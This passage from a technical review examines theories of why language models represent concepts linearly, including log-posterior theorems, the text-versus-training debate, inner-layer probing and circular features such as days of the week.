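If the posteriors are 0.9 for female and 0.1 for male, the log-odds are log 9, or about 2.2, and the context vector is b + 2.2a. If the posteriors are reversed, the vector is b − 2.2a. A linear probe w with w·a = 1 recovers the log-odds in both cases after subtracting w·b, and adding 4.4a turns the second vector into the first. The same vector a thus accounts for parallel differences, probing and steering, and Liu and colleagues present this as a unified explanation.

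### How good the approximation is

Liu and colleagues drop the remainders under three conditions. Given the text and next token, one list c must have probability at least 1 − ε. The total variation distance (TV) between p(c | y) and p(c | y₀), which is half the sum of their absolute differences, must be small compared with 1/|log ε|. Replacing y₀ with y must also change log p(c | x, y₀) by less than a small number δ. The difference between the remainders is then at most about 2·TV·|log ε| + δ.

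These conditions also shrink the part of the equation that the theorem keeps. By Bayes' rule, the change in the third condition equals the log-odds of y over y₀ given c, minus their log-odds given x. If this change is smaller than δ for every c and x, the log-odds of the two tokens vary by less than 2δ across all texts. As δ approaches zero, the effect of the text on the choice between them disappears.

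*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by five of the same researchers, proves that the weighted sum of log posteriors in step 3 tends to zero under a similar total variation condition. The remainders need to be small relative to that sum, but the conditions don't ensure this.

Suppose the vocabulary is just "he" and "she", and the only concept is whether a passage is about a man or a woman. The two kinds of passage are equally common. The next token is "she" with probability 0.9 after a passage about a woman and 0.1 after one about a man. The weights in step 3 are then 0.8 and −0.8.

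| Posterior of "woman" | Log-odds of "woman" | "She" over "he", linear formula | "She" over "he", true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.52 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.68 | 2.11 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 5.53 | 2.19 |

The true log-odds of "she" over "he" cannot exceed log 9, however certain the text makes the concept. The formula therefore becomes less accurate as the posterior becomes more concentrated, although the theorem needs a concentrated posterior. Making the tokens less informative reduces the error, but it also reduces the true log-odds. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the formula gives 0.69 in the last row, where the true value is 0.20. The error falls from 3.3 to 0.5, but the formula now gives 3.4 times the true value instead of 2.5 times.

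The formula is exact if each token fixes all the concepts, because log p(y | x) is then log p(c | x) plus a constant. This condition still allows dependent concepts, partial evidence and several tokens with the same concept values. But it is one of the restrictions that Liu and colleagues set out to remove, and ambiguous words violate it.

A probe can classify passages accurately even when the formula does not hold. In the table, the true log-odds rise with the posterior, so a threshold on the context vector still separates passages about women from passages about men. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that context vectors are linear in log posteriors.

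### Tests on simulated data and pretrained models

Liu and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy in simulations. They generated binary concepts from random dependency graphs, with conditional probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and converted them into binary observations. They then trained a small network to predict a hidden observation from the others. With three concepts, a linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observations grew, which fits the idea that more informative texts help. Accuracy also held up with four to eight concepts and with denser graphs.

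For pretrained models, they used the 27 sets of word pairs from Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed the average difference between the models' vectors for the paired words, trained a probe to tell the words apart, and scaled both vectors to length 1. They argued that the dot product of a concept's difference with its own probe should be close to 1, and that its dot products with other concepts' probes should be lower. They found this pattern in LLaMA-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Pythia models, using shuffled labels as a baseline. The pattern persisted when they used half of the pairs for the differences and the other half for the probes. Eight new sets, including "authentic" and "fake", gave similar results.

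These tests support linear probes and shared directions, but they provide little evidence about log posteriors, because many other theories also predict that a probe will line up with the difference between the groups it separates. The scaling is also a problem, because the theorem implies that w·a = 1 before scaling, which doesn't require w and a to point the same way. In the altered four-word model, for example, the gender probe (1, 0) and the steering vector (1, −1) have a cosine of only 0.71.

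Liu and colleagues also tried to check the conditions for dropping the remainders. They normalised the outputs of the 27 probes to sum to 1 and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The total variation distances ranged up to 0.29, and the largest product of a distance and |log ε| was 0.086, so they concluded that the remainder was negligible. But ε should be close to zero, and their estimate was 0.75, even though they took it from the most concentrated 5 per cent of cases. The products were small because ε was so close to 1 that |log ε| was only 0.29. With ε = 0.01, the same distances would give products of up to 1.35.

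### From combinations to single concepts

The theorem concerns the posteriors of whole combinations, such as "female and royal". The posterior of "female" alone is the sum of the posteriors of all combinations that include it, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the separate logarithms. *Concept Component Analysis* raises this objection and replaces the earlier theorem with one about the log posteriors of individual concepts.

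The new theorem assumes that the text almost settles every concept. The posterior of a combination is then close to the product of the separate posteriors. If the logarithms are close too, and all the concepts are binary, the formula becomes

f(x) ≈ a₁ · (log-odds of concept 1) + a₂ · (log-odds of concept 2) + … + b

The earlier paper relies on the same step to explain parallel differences. Both papers measure closeness by KL divergence, which gives little weight to improbable combinations, but the theorem uses the logarithms of their probabilities. Suppose the posterior given a text is 0.97 for "common man" and 0.01 for each of the other three combinations of gender and rank. The KL divergence between this posterior and the product of its marginals is only 0.03. But the product is 0.0004 for "royal woman" instead of 0.01, an error of 3.2 in the logarithm. If the three small posteriors fall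 to 0.001 each, the divergence falls to 0.005 and the error in the logarithm rises to 5.5.

#### More concepts than dimensions

Twelve binary concepts have 4,096 combinations, the same as the number of dimensions in LLaMA-2's context vectors. With more concepts, A maps a longer list of log posteriors to 4,096 numbers, so texts with different posteriors can have the same context vector. The conference abstract of *I Predict Therefore I Am* nevertheless describes the linear transformation as invertible, but the full text doesn't use that word.

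An earlier version of the theorem assumed that a square matrix with entries p(c | y) − p(c | y₀), for all values of c, was invertible. It can't be, because the entries for each token add up to zero. This alone is harmless, since posteriors always add up to 1, but information is lost when there are more combinations than dimensions.

If the formula for single concepts holds, the problem is much smaller, because each binary concept needs only one direction. LLaMA-2 could then have separate probes for up to 4,096 concepts. With more concepts, the directions are not linearly independent, so linear probes cannot recover all the log-odds exactly. *Concept Component Analysis* acknowledges that many decompositions then fit the same vectors, and that some may capture noise instead of concepts. It proposes choosing among them by assuming that only a few concepts are active in any text.

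### What follows for sparse autoencoders

Researchers already make a similar assumption when they use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a model's vectors from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. They hope each feature matches a concept, but this is hard to check because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts. Liu and colleagues infer from their theorem that a feature for gender should rise and fall with the posterior of gender, which they estimate with a probe trained on word pairs.

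They applied this test to four kinds of autoencoder, each with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia models. In the two larger models, the average correlation between the best-matching features and the probes across the 27 concepts ranged from 0.69 to 0.77. Their own design, which also encourages features to share a low-dimensional structure, had the highest averages, but led the next best by only 0.01. They suggest that sparsity alone may not be enough to separate concepts.

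The scores for individual concepts may be unreliable. In the largest model, their design scored 0.64 for gender and 0.995 for pronouns and possessives, but the second concept has only four word pairs. With so many features to choose from, one could match those pairs by chance.

*Concept Component Analysis* goes further and changes the autoencoder's design. If the features are log posteriors, a value of 0 means a probability of 1, so the concept is fully active. The method therefore applies the sparsity penalty to an approximate exponential of the features, and drops the usual nonlinear step in computing them. The best version had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80, against 0.60 to 0.70 for standard autoencoders. It often did better on 113 classification tasks with few training examples, but the differences were not statistically significant. It also did better on nearly all of eight tasks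 where the test data differed from the training data. These results suggest that the method is useful, but they don't prove the theorem that inspired it.

### Whether the variables are the ones people name

None of the theorem's assumptions refer to human concepts. Suppose we describe people by gender and rank, which gives four combinations, man, woman, king and queen. We could also describe them by gender and an artificial concept, "blick", which is true of women and kings and false of men and queens. Both descriptions give the same four combinations with the same probabilities, so the theorem applies equally to both.

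The result about single concepts cannot hold for both descriptions. In the first, man and woman differ only in gender, so the difference between contexts that indicate them should lie along the gender direction. In the second, "blick" is false of both man and queen, so they differ only in gender, and the difference between their contexts should also lie along the gender direction. The difference between woman and queen would then lie along it too, leaving no separate direction for rank.

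Favouring gender and rank over gender and "blick" requires an additional fact about text, such as that evidence about gender and evidence about rank combine independently. This condition is close to the ratio condition behind word analogies, and it doesn't follow from the theorem about latent variables.

Liu and colleagues give an informal reason to expect models to learn variables that people would recognize. People write using their own simplified picture of the world, so a model trained on their text should learn that picture. This is plausible for gender, which affects many words, but it doesn't show that people have a name for every variable a model needs.

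Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, points out that predictions alone determine the original variables only up to an invertible matrix. A model can also discard information without increasing its loss if that information never changes the next-token probabilities. A concept that helps generate a text may therefore be missing from the context vector if it never changes those probabilities.

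## Text or training: which does the work?

Even under the best conditions, a model's predictions determine its vectors only up to an invertible matrix. Explanations differ on whether that is enough to account for linear concepts. In some, the probabilities in text already make concepts linear, so any method that learns those probabilities will produce parallel differences. In others, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model's numbers) adds linear structure that the probabilities don't determine.

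### What each side predicts

Suppose researchers keep the optimiser but rewrite the training text so that the odds of "queen" over "king" no longer move in proportion to the odds of "woman" over "man". If the text is what makes the vector differences between the words in each pair parallel, they should stop being parallel. If training is the cause, they could stay nearly parallel, as they did in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues with random dependencies. Now suppose the researchers keep the text and change the optimiser. The differences should stay parallel if the text is the cause, as long as the models predict equally well, but they could change if training is the cause.

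The identifiability theorems narrow the dispute, because if models have equal width, meet the diversity condition and make identical predictions, the same differences are exactly parallel in all of them. Training can still matter in two ways. It can affect the odds between two very unlikely words, which the text barely constrains, and it can determine which set of vectors a model learns among those that give the same predictions.

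### Linear relations and their frequency in text

The best evidence from large models that text matters comes from *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025). A survey by Lee and colleagues lists it as the only empirical analysis of when linear representations occur.

Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, but dropped one from the analysis because most of its answers were "Antarctica". Following the method of Hernandez and colleagues, they used eight examples to estimate a linear map for each relation. The map takes the hidden state of the subject ("Miles Davis") in a middle layer to the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They scored each map on faithfulness, which is how often it gives the same answer as the model,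 and causality, which is how often an edit based on it changes the model's answer to a chosen one, such as "guitar". They preferred causality because a model early in training often gives the same answer to everything, which makes faithfulness too easy to achieve.

The study used OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, trained on the Dolma corpus, and GPT-J, trained on the Pile. For the OLMo models, it counted how often each subject and object appeared in the same training sequence, up to each of eight points in training between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, it had counts only for the whole corpus.

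Causality scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred. Relations scored above 0.9 on average once their subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Some relations below these thresholds also became linear. In the OLMo models, it made little difference when in training a relation passed the threshold.

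Merullo and colleagues also trained a regression to estimate how often an object appeared in the training text from the quality of the linear maps and the language model's confidence in its answers. On relations left out of the fitting, about 70 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count. A regression fitted to OLMo-7B achieved 65 per cent on GPT-J, against 42 per cent for one that used only the language model's confidence and accuracy. Fitting to GPT-J and testing on OLMo-7B gave only a small gain, 49 per cent against 41. Individual estimates could be far off. For the constellation Boötes, the regression estimated 974,550 occurrences, when the true count was 2,817.

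#### Why the correlation doesn't settle the question

Models are also more accurate on frequent facts. In the final OLMo models, causality and accuracy differed by only 11 percentage points on average, so it is hard to tell whether frequency makes a relation linear or just helps the model learn it. A few relations with larger gaps help distinguish these explanations. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but causality was only 44 per cent, and those stars and constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average.

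A deeper problem with using counts as evidence for the text view is that the criterion of proportional log-odds depends only on probabilities. Duplicating the whole corpus would double every count but leave the probabilities unchanged. Frequency must therefore matter for some other reason, which may be noise. In *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018) observed that word analogies hold mostly for frequent pairs, whose vectors reproduce the statistics of the text with less error. But the optimiser can also adjust the vectors at every occurrence, so a threshold of 1,000 occurrences could equally be a threshold of 1,000 useful updates. The fourfold difference between the two OLMo models suggests that a count in the text is not enough on its own.

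Merullo and colleagues suggest manipulating training data to reach chosen frequencies. Doing that for one relation, with everything else fixed, would show whether frequency is a cause of linearity. Comparing the effects of adding new sentences and repeating old ones might then show whether the extra information or the extra updates matter.

### Changing the text alone

Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) changed the training text for word vectors in this way. In *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, they removed the sentences that contain both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The analogies still held in the resulting vectors, as the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues predicts. Chiang and colleagues concluded that these co-occurrences are not the main source of the regularity.

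Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, found the same robustness for the months, whose vectors form a circle in calendar order. They took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words from Wikipedia and deleted every entry that paired two months. The 1,000-dimensional vectors computed from the rest still put the months in order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry enough information about the time of year to restore the circle. In a smaller test, a handful of seasonal words were enough, but the numbers from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

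These results don't contradict the correlation in language models, but they make it harder to interpret. The number of times "France" and "Paris" appear together may be a proxy for how much text there is about countries and capitals in general. But a model could hardly learn who sings in a particular band without text that connects the singer's name to the band's, so direct co-occurrence may matter more for facts than for gender or season.

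The word-vector results are good evidence that text can be sufficient. Karkada and colleagues computed their vectors from the altered table, with no gradient descent to add anything. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (2023) extends this to the class of training objectives that pull together the vectors of words that co-occur and push other vectors apart. For these objectives, the parallel lines come largely from the co-occurrence statistics. However, factoring a table into vectors also requires choosing coordinates. The usual choice gives both sides equal weight, and a language model need not do the same.

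### Changing one factor at a time in language models

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, come closest to testing text and training separately in language models. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. Then they tested, for the numbers 0 to 999, whether a linear probe could read properties such as the last digit from a number's token embedding. A probe scores 0 if it does no better than guessing and 100 if it is perfect.

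First they kept the architecture (a transformer) and the optimiser (Muon, a recent alternative to Adam) and altered the text.

| Change to the text | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2 |
| Sequences cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Sequences cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between sequences | 28.8 |
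| Each number replaced by a random draw | about 0 |

The random draws kept each number's overall frequency, so frequency alone was not enough for the probe to work. The probe depended on the connection between numbers and the text around them.

Then they kept the text and changed the optimiser and the architecture. AdamW is Adam with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time.

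| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, stayed near zero with AdamW until the researchers added residual connections, which let information skip layers. So all three factors matter. The text had a larger effect than the optimiser, but the comparison is a little unfair because some of the altered texts contained almost no useful information about numbers, while both optimisers are good.

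The pattern was clearer in models trained only on sums. When numbers had up to nine digits and took several tokens, probes read the last digit almost perfectly with either optimiser. When every number fitted into one token, the probes performed near chance, and the vectors varied with the optimiser and the random start. Fu and colleagues explain that adding long numbers in three-digit pieces forces the model to work out remainders, whereas adding single tokens doesn't. The optimiser therefore had more effect in the single-token task, which constrained the vectors less, much as one would expect if training determines whatever the data don't.

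These experiments still don't separate the two causes. They measured whether a probe works, not whether differences are parallel. They also trained each model on the same amount of text rather than to the same accuracy, so the transformer could have scored higher with Muon simply because it learned the text's probabilities better.

### The puzzle of the missing distortions

Another argument for training comes from plots that many researchers have published. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, and plots along the first two often show parallel differences. Marconato and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't predict this. Without the diversity condition, the part of a token difference outside the subspace N never affects a score, so it could be large and irregular enough to dominate the plot and hide the parallel lines. Since the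 lines are visible, something must be keeping that part small.

Marconato and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers may happen to choose a width at which the diversity condition holds, so that N is the whole space and no part of it is unused. Alternatively, the training algorithm or architecture may have an inductive bias, which makes training more likely to produce some of the equivalent models than others.

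The first explanation is plausible for exactly parallel differences, because the diversity condition is easy to meet, but real differences are not exactly parallel. Suppose two gender differences are (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), with a cosine of 0.9998. If we multiply the second entry of every token vector by 1,000 and divide the second entry of every context vector by 1,000, all the scores stay the same and the diversity condition still holds. But the differences become (1, 10) and (1, −10), with a cosine of −0.98, and a plot would mainly show the second entry. Diversity therefore cannot explain why trained models resemble the first version rather than the second. Some bias must favor the first version, even if text statistics made the differences nearly parallel to begin with.

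That bias could come from ordinary gradient descent and weight decay. Plain gradient descent never changes the part of a token vector that is perpendicular to every context vector, so that part keeps its starting value, which is usually small. Weight decay shrinks it further. With a step size of 0.0003 and a decay rate of 0.1, 100,000 steps would reduce it by a factor of about 20. Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory implies that penalizing the lengths of both token and context vectors also discourages lopsided scaling like that in the example. The argument is less certain for real models because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, so it can change the perpendicular part too. Weight decay in a transformer also acts on the weights that compute the context vectors, not directly on those vectors.

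### Changing the training alone

Different optimisers can almost certainly lead to different solutions. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimiser affects what a network learns as well as how fast. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) gives an example relevant to the limited-width view. Stochastic gradient descent learns features one by one, strongest first, while Muon learns them all at the same rate. If this also holds for language models, a pattern's strength in the text, or its frequency times its usefulness, would not be enough to predict which concepts become linear first. The paper did not test for parallel differences.

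Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with very different internal vectors. The range of possible vectors is much narrower for networks whose outputs are robust to small random changes in their weights, and those vectors have to be specific to the task. If the noise in ordinary training favours robust networks, which is a further assumption, it could be another source of bias.

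Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) changed only the training loss in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They trained a "teacher" network to recognise 33 kinds of bird and, separately, 33 attributes such as the colour of the crest. "Student" networks with the same architecture then learned to imitate only the teacher's output for the kinds of bird. Some students minimised the KL divergence from the teacher. Others minimised the differences between their scores and the teacher's, which gives unlikely answers as much weight as likely ones.

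| Network | Accuracy, kind of bird | Accuracy of linear probe, attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student, KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student, absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student, squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Guessing would get about 3% of the attributes right. Students that were equally good at the task therefore kept either most of the teacher's linear concepts or almost none, depending on the loss function used to train them.

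The students were equally accurate but predicted different probabilities, and those trained on score differences ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence. The text view allows linear concepts to differ when probabilities do, so this result is not clear evidence for training. The students were also image networks, and they differed in their loss, not their optimiser. However, Nielsen and colleagues note that researchers have found linear similarity between models trained with cross-entropy, even though their own theory guarantees very little of it. They suggest that the early phase of training may help to produce it.

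### An experiment that would separate them

No experiment described here separates the effect of the text from the effect of training. That would require comparing models that have matched next-token probabilities but were trained by different algorithms, and checking each for parallel differences.

An artificial language would be the best place to start, because researchers would know its true probabilities. They could train models of the same architecture, width and vocabulary with plain gradient descent, Adam and Muon, with and without weight decay, and from small and large random initial weights. Ideally they would also include a method that doesn't use gradients. They would stop each model at the same small distance from the true probabilities, and use widths well above the number of concepts so that non-linear solutions are possible. Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with known probabilities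 and two optimisers, but they didn't match the models' losses or use wide models.

Two models can have a small KL divergence and still differ widely in the odds they give between unlikely words. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if no probability falls below some τ, the squared difference between the models' scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. But with 32,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/32,000, which makes that factor at least 13.8 million. Researchers would therefore have to compare scores directly to know whether two models agree.

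They would then measure the cosines between pair differences twice, once with the ordinary dot product and once with the causal inner product, using the formula M = Σ⁻¹. The causal cosines are the same for all models that meet the diversity condition and make identical predictions. If the algorithms gave different ordinary cosines but the same causal ones, training would affect only the choice of coordinates. If the causal cosines differed as well, the models would have to assign different odds in cases where they had not been matched, and training would be adding linear structure in the stronger sense. If neither differed, the text would be the better explanation, at least for the algorithms tested.

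A second set of models would use the same algorithm but vary the language. Evidence about gender would change how likely "queen" is relative to "king" by varying multiples of its effect on "woman" relative to "man", while every word stayed equally common. Nobody knows the true probabilities in real text, so researchers could only match models to one another there. They could still do that with a shared vocabulary and several optimisers, using models the size of those Fu and colleagues trained.

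## Where the proofs stop: inner layers and concepts that are not single directions

The experiment just described would measure only the vectors that enter the softmax formula, but most probing and steering experiments use the hidden states of inner layers. The derivations barely constrain those hidden states, because later layers can reshape them before they reach the output. For example, two models could make the same predictions even if one stores gender along a line in every layer and the other stores it along a curve in layer 10 and straightens the curve in layer 20.

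### Linearity in the middle layers

In their survey, Lee and colleagues ask why experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of a model when the theorems concern its end. In the Othello model, the probes for "my piece or your piece" reached near-perfect accuracy in the fourth of seven layers. Turner and colleagues in 2023 and Tigges and colleagues in 2024 found that probing and steering for sentiment and toxicity worked best in the middle layers and less well in later ones. When Gurnee and Tegmark probed for dates and places, accuracy stopped improving about halfway through the model. Agarwal and colleagues tested six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, in a 28-layer model and got their best results at the fifteenth layer. The non-linear representations researchers have found, such as spirals for numbers, came most often from the last layer.

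These studies used different models, concepts and datasets, so they don't establish one best depth. But several compared layers within a single model, which strengthens the evidence for the pattern. One plausible reason for the decline is that only information that helps predict the next token is useful in the last layer, and the sentiment of a whole review may matter little there. That would explain why information fades near the output, but not why it was linear in earlier layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

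They also propose that researchers always name the model, layer, feature and dataset, and say whether they mean that the model forms a linear representation or that it uses one.

### An argument from the architecture

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that linear readouts occur throughout a transformer, not only at its output. Attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, are the main example. A head uses a non-linear calculation to decide how much to take from each position, but what it takes is the hidden state multiplied by a fixed matrix W. If position j carries a feature along the direction d in the amount α_j, and a_j is the head's attention to that position, the head's output contains

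(Σ a_j α_j) Wd

The direction Wd is the same for every text, and only the amount varies. Saurez and colleagues also prove that layer normalisation, which rescales hidden states, turns almost any fixed direction into another fixed direction.

Their main theorem concerns what they call communicable features. A feature is communicable if at least two contexts share a value of it and there is a fixed vector φ such that, for every context c with hidden state h(c),

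φ·(W h(c)) = g(the feature's value in c)

(The function g must assign different numbers to different feature values, since otherwise φ = 0 would make every feature communicable.) The theorem states that the hidden states then carry the relevant information in a subspace that is the same for every context. To prove it, let w = Wᵀφ, so that w·h(c) depends only on the feature's value. The hidden states of two contexts with the same value can then differ only in directions perpendicular to w. For a feature with K values, the subspace needs at most K − 1 dimensions, so a binary feature needs only one.

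The theorem follows mostly from the definition, which already requires a fixed linear readout. That readout, w, is a linear probe. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model makes gender or truthfulness readable with a linear probe.

The transformer architecture doesn't force every useful feature to be readable by a linear probe either, because it includes MLP blocks, small non-linear networks that process each position separately. The artificial concept "blick", for example, is true of women and kings and false of men and queens. In the four-word model, the vectors for "woman" and "king" add up to the same total as those for "man" and "queen", so any linear probe must give the two pairs the same total score and cannot pick out blick. The sum s of a vector's two entries is 0 for "man", 1 for "woman" and "king", and 2 for "queen", so max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s − 1) is 1 for "woman" and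 "king" and 0 for the other two. An MLP block can compute this with two neurons, so a later layer could use blick even though no linear probe would find it in the original vectors.

A linear output layer also doesn't make the differences between counterfactual pairs parallel. The earlier three-dimensional model had a linear output layer, and the first entry of its context vectors gave the gender in every context, but its two gender differences were at right angles.

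Saurez and colleagues tested the theory by replacing the usual linear output layer of two-layer transformers with a small non-linear network. They trained these models to divide whole numbers modulo 97. The models reached about 95 per cent accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20 per cent. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the probe succeeded. The difference from ordinary models is partly a matter of definition, because a linear output layer with 95 per cent accuracy is itself a linear probe with that accuracy. Still, the result counts against Jiang and colleagues' view that linear structure is not specific to any architecture.

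They also test the inner layers directly. They argue that the hidden state for the word "France" should point along the direction for France, and so should help to recognise "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The proof assumes that any component in other directions is small, so whether the hidden state points this way is largely an empirical question. In 86 to 98 per cent of Llama-3-8B's attention heads, depending on the dataset, the class word was more similar on average to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes. Classifying descriptions by their projection onto the class words, with no further training, was 83 per cent accurate for five countries, 84 per cent for six kinds of animal and 52 per cent for six emotions.

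These figures come from the best attention head for each task, and choosing the best of about a thousand heads tends to overstate accuracy. GPT-2 also did much worse, with 25 per cent for animals and 17 per cent for emotions, where guessing would give 17 per cent. Still, the larger models' results are reasonable evidence of shared directions in inner layers, whatever causes them. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say when a feature's subspace shrinks to a single direction.

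### Days of the week on a circle

The best-known case where it doesn't shrink comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They looked for features that need several dimensions and cannot be split up. They call a feature reducible if it consists of two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude might, or of parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might. To find irreducible features, they grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and examined each group. In both models, the days of the week and the months each lay around a circle in calendar order.

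If the days of the week lie on a circle, with day k at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), the step from Monday to Tuesday has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with the step from Tuesday to Wednesday and −0.90 with the step from Thursday to Friday. The steps point in different directions, so no single vector can represent "one day later", although the representation is still linear in other ways.

| Claim | True of seven days on a circle? |
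|---|---|
| All steps to the next day point in one direction | No |
| Adding one fixed vector turns each day into the next | No |
| A linear probe can pick out each day | Yes |
| One fixed matrix turns each day into the next | Yes, a rotation |
| All the days lie in a low-dimensional subspace | Yes, a plane |

The probe for Monday can use Monday's own vector as its weights. Monday then scores 1, its neighbours score 0.62 and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. The circle thus refutes the claim that every concept is a single direction, which the "subspace" sense of Park and colleagues requires of a binary concept. It doesn't refute the broader claim that every concept occupies some low-dimensional subspace. Engels and colleagues accept this and describe their features as linear in the broader sense.

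They also tested whether models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and similar ones about months. Llama solved 29 of 49 problems about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral solved 31 and 125. The researchers fitted a plane in which the hidden states for the starting day lay around a circle. They moved the hidden state to another day's position in that plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model's answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a prompt about the other day. When they tried positions throughout the plane, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

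This is strong evidence that the plane is enough to encode the day, but weaker evidence that the model does arithmetic by rotation, since later layers might read the day from the circle and calculate in some other way. According to a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by base-10 addition. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and didn't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

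### Why text statistics produce curves

In their paper on symmetry, Karkada and colleagues derive the circle from the same kind of co-occurrence table that others have used to explain parallel differences. They assume that only the time between two months affects how much more often than chance they appear near each other.

1. The table's entry for months i and j is C(i − j), so each row is the row above shifted by one place.
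2. Multiplying the table by the wave cos(2πkj/12) gives the same wave multiplied by a constant, λ_k = Σ C(m) cos(2πkm/12), where the sum runs over the twelve possible gaps m. The wave sin(2πkj/12) has the same constant.
3. The table's patterns are therefore waves, and most come in pairs of equal strength. As in other word-vector models, each word's entry for a pattern is scaled by the square root of the pattern's strength.
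4. Apart from a constant that all months share, the slowest pair is usually the strongest. Its two entries trace out a circle. Faster waves add ripples in other dimensions.

Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decline in C fits real text well. If C(m) = exp(−m/3), where m is the gap in months, then λ₁ is 2.03 and λ₂ is 0.53, so the first ripple is about half the size of the circle.

The same calculation connects circles with the simplices that Park and colleagues predicted for categories. Seven days have three pairs of waves, so they span six dimensions, which matches the K − 1 dimensions that Saurez and colleagues give for K categories. If all pairs of different days are equally associated, the three pairs of waves are equally strong and the days form a regular simplex. If neighbouring days are more strongly associated than distant ones, the slowest pair of waves dominates and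 the simplex flattens towards a circle.

For sequences that don't wrap around, such as years, the patterns are still waves and the words lie along a rippled curve. A weighted sum of the waves can approximate the year, and adding each faster wave makes the approximation more accurate. A linear probe can therefore read the year accurately even though the representation is far from a straight line. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and derives the spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had recently found in large language models.

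These proofs cover word vectors, not transformers. Karkada and colleagues found that the hidden states of a language model closely match the predicted shapes. They suggest that models learn simple pairwise statistics early and build on them later. This explanation is plausible, but it does not derive the result for inner layers.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, start from the concept instead of the text. They treat a feature as a set of values with distances between them, such as the colour wheel, and assume that each value corresponds continuously to one unit vector. They also assume that, for nearby values at distance d, the cosine similarity of the vectors is g(d²), where g is a smooth function that falls as d grows. Since g(0) = 1, the squared distance between two unit vectors is

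2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

Every short step in the concept therefore becomes a step in the vector space scaled by the same factor, √(−2g′(0)). Adding up the steps shows that lengths along the curve are proportional to distances in the concept, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2, the order of the years 1900 to 1999 along such a curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order.

The theorem does not determine the curve's shape, because a curve with no ripples could meet the same conditions. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful. If a vector contains z, z² and z³ as separate entries, a weighted sum can compute any cubic function of z, so later layers can compute more functions of z from it.

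The two theories are slightly inconsistent. If association declines exponentially, the squared distance between neighbouring vectors is proportional to d rather than d². The curve's length would then grow without limit as it is divided into smaller steps, which the smooth g of Modell and colleagues rules out. Limited width removes the inconsistency by cutting off the highest-frequency waves.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

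Seven points can form a circle without being part of a continuous ring. Engels and colleagues thought the days of the week might be part of one, because Mistral placed "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B.

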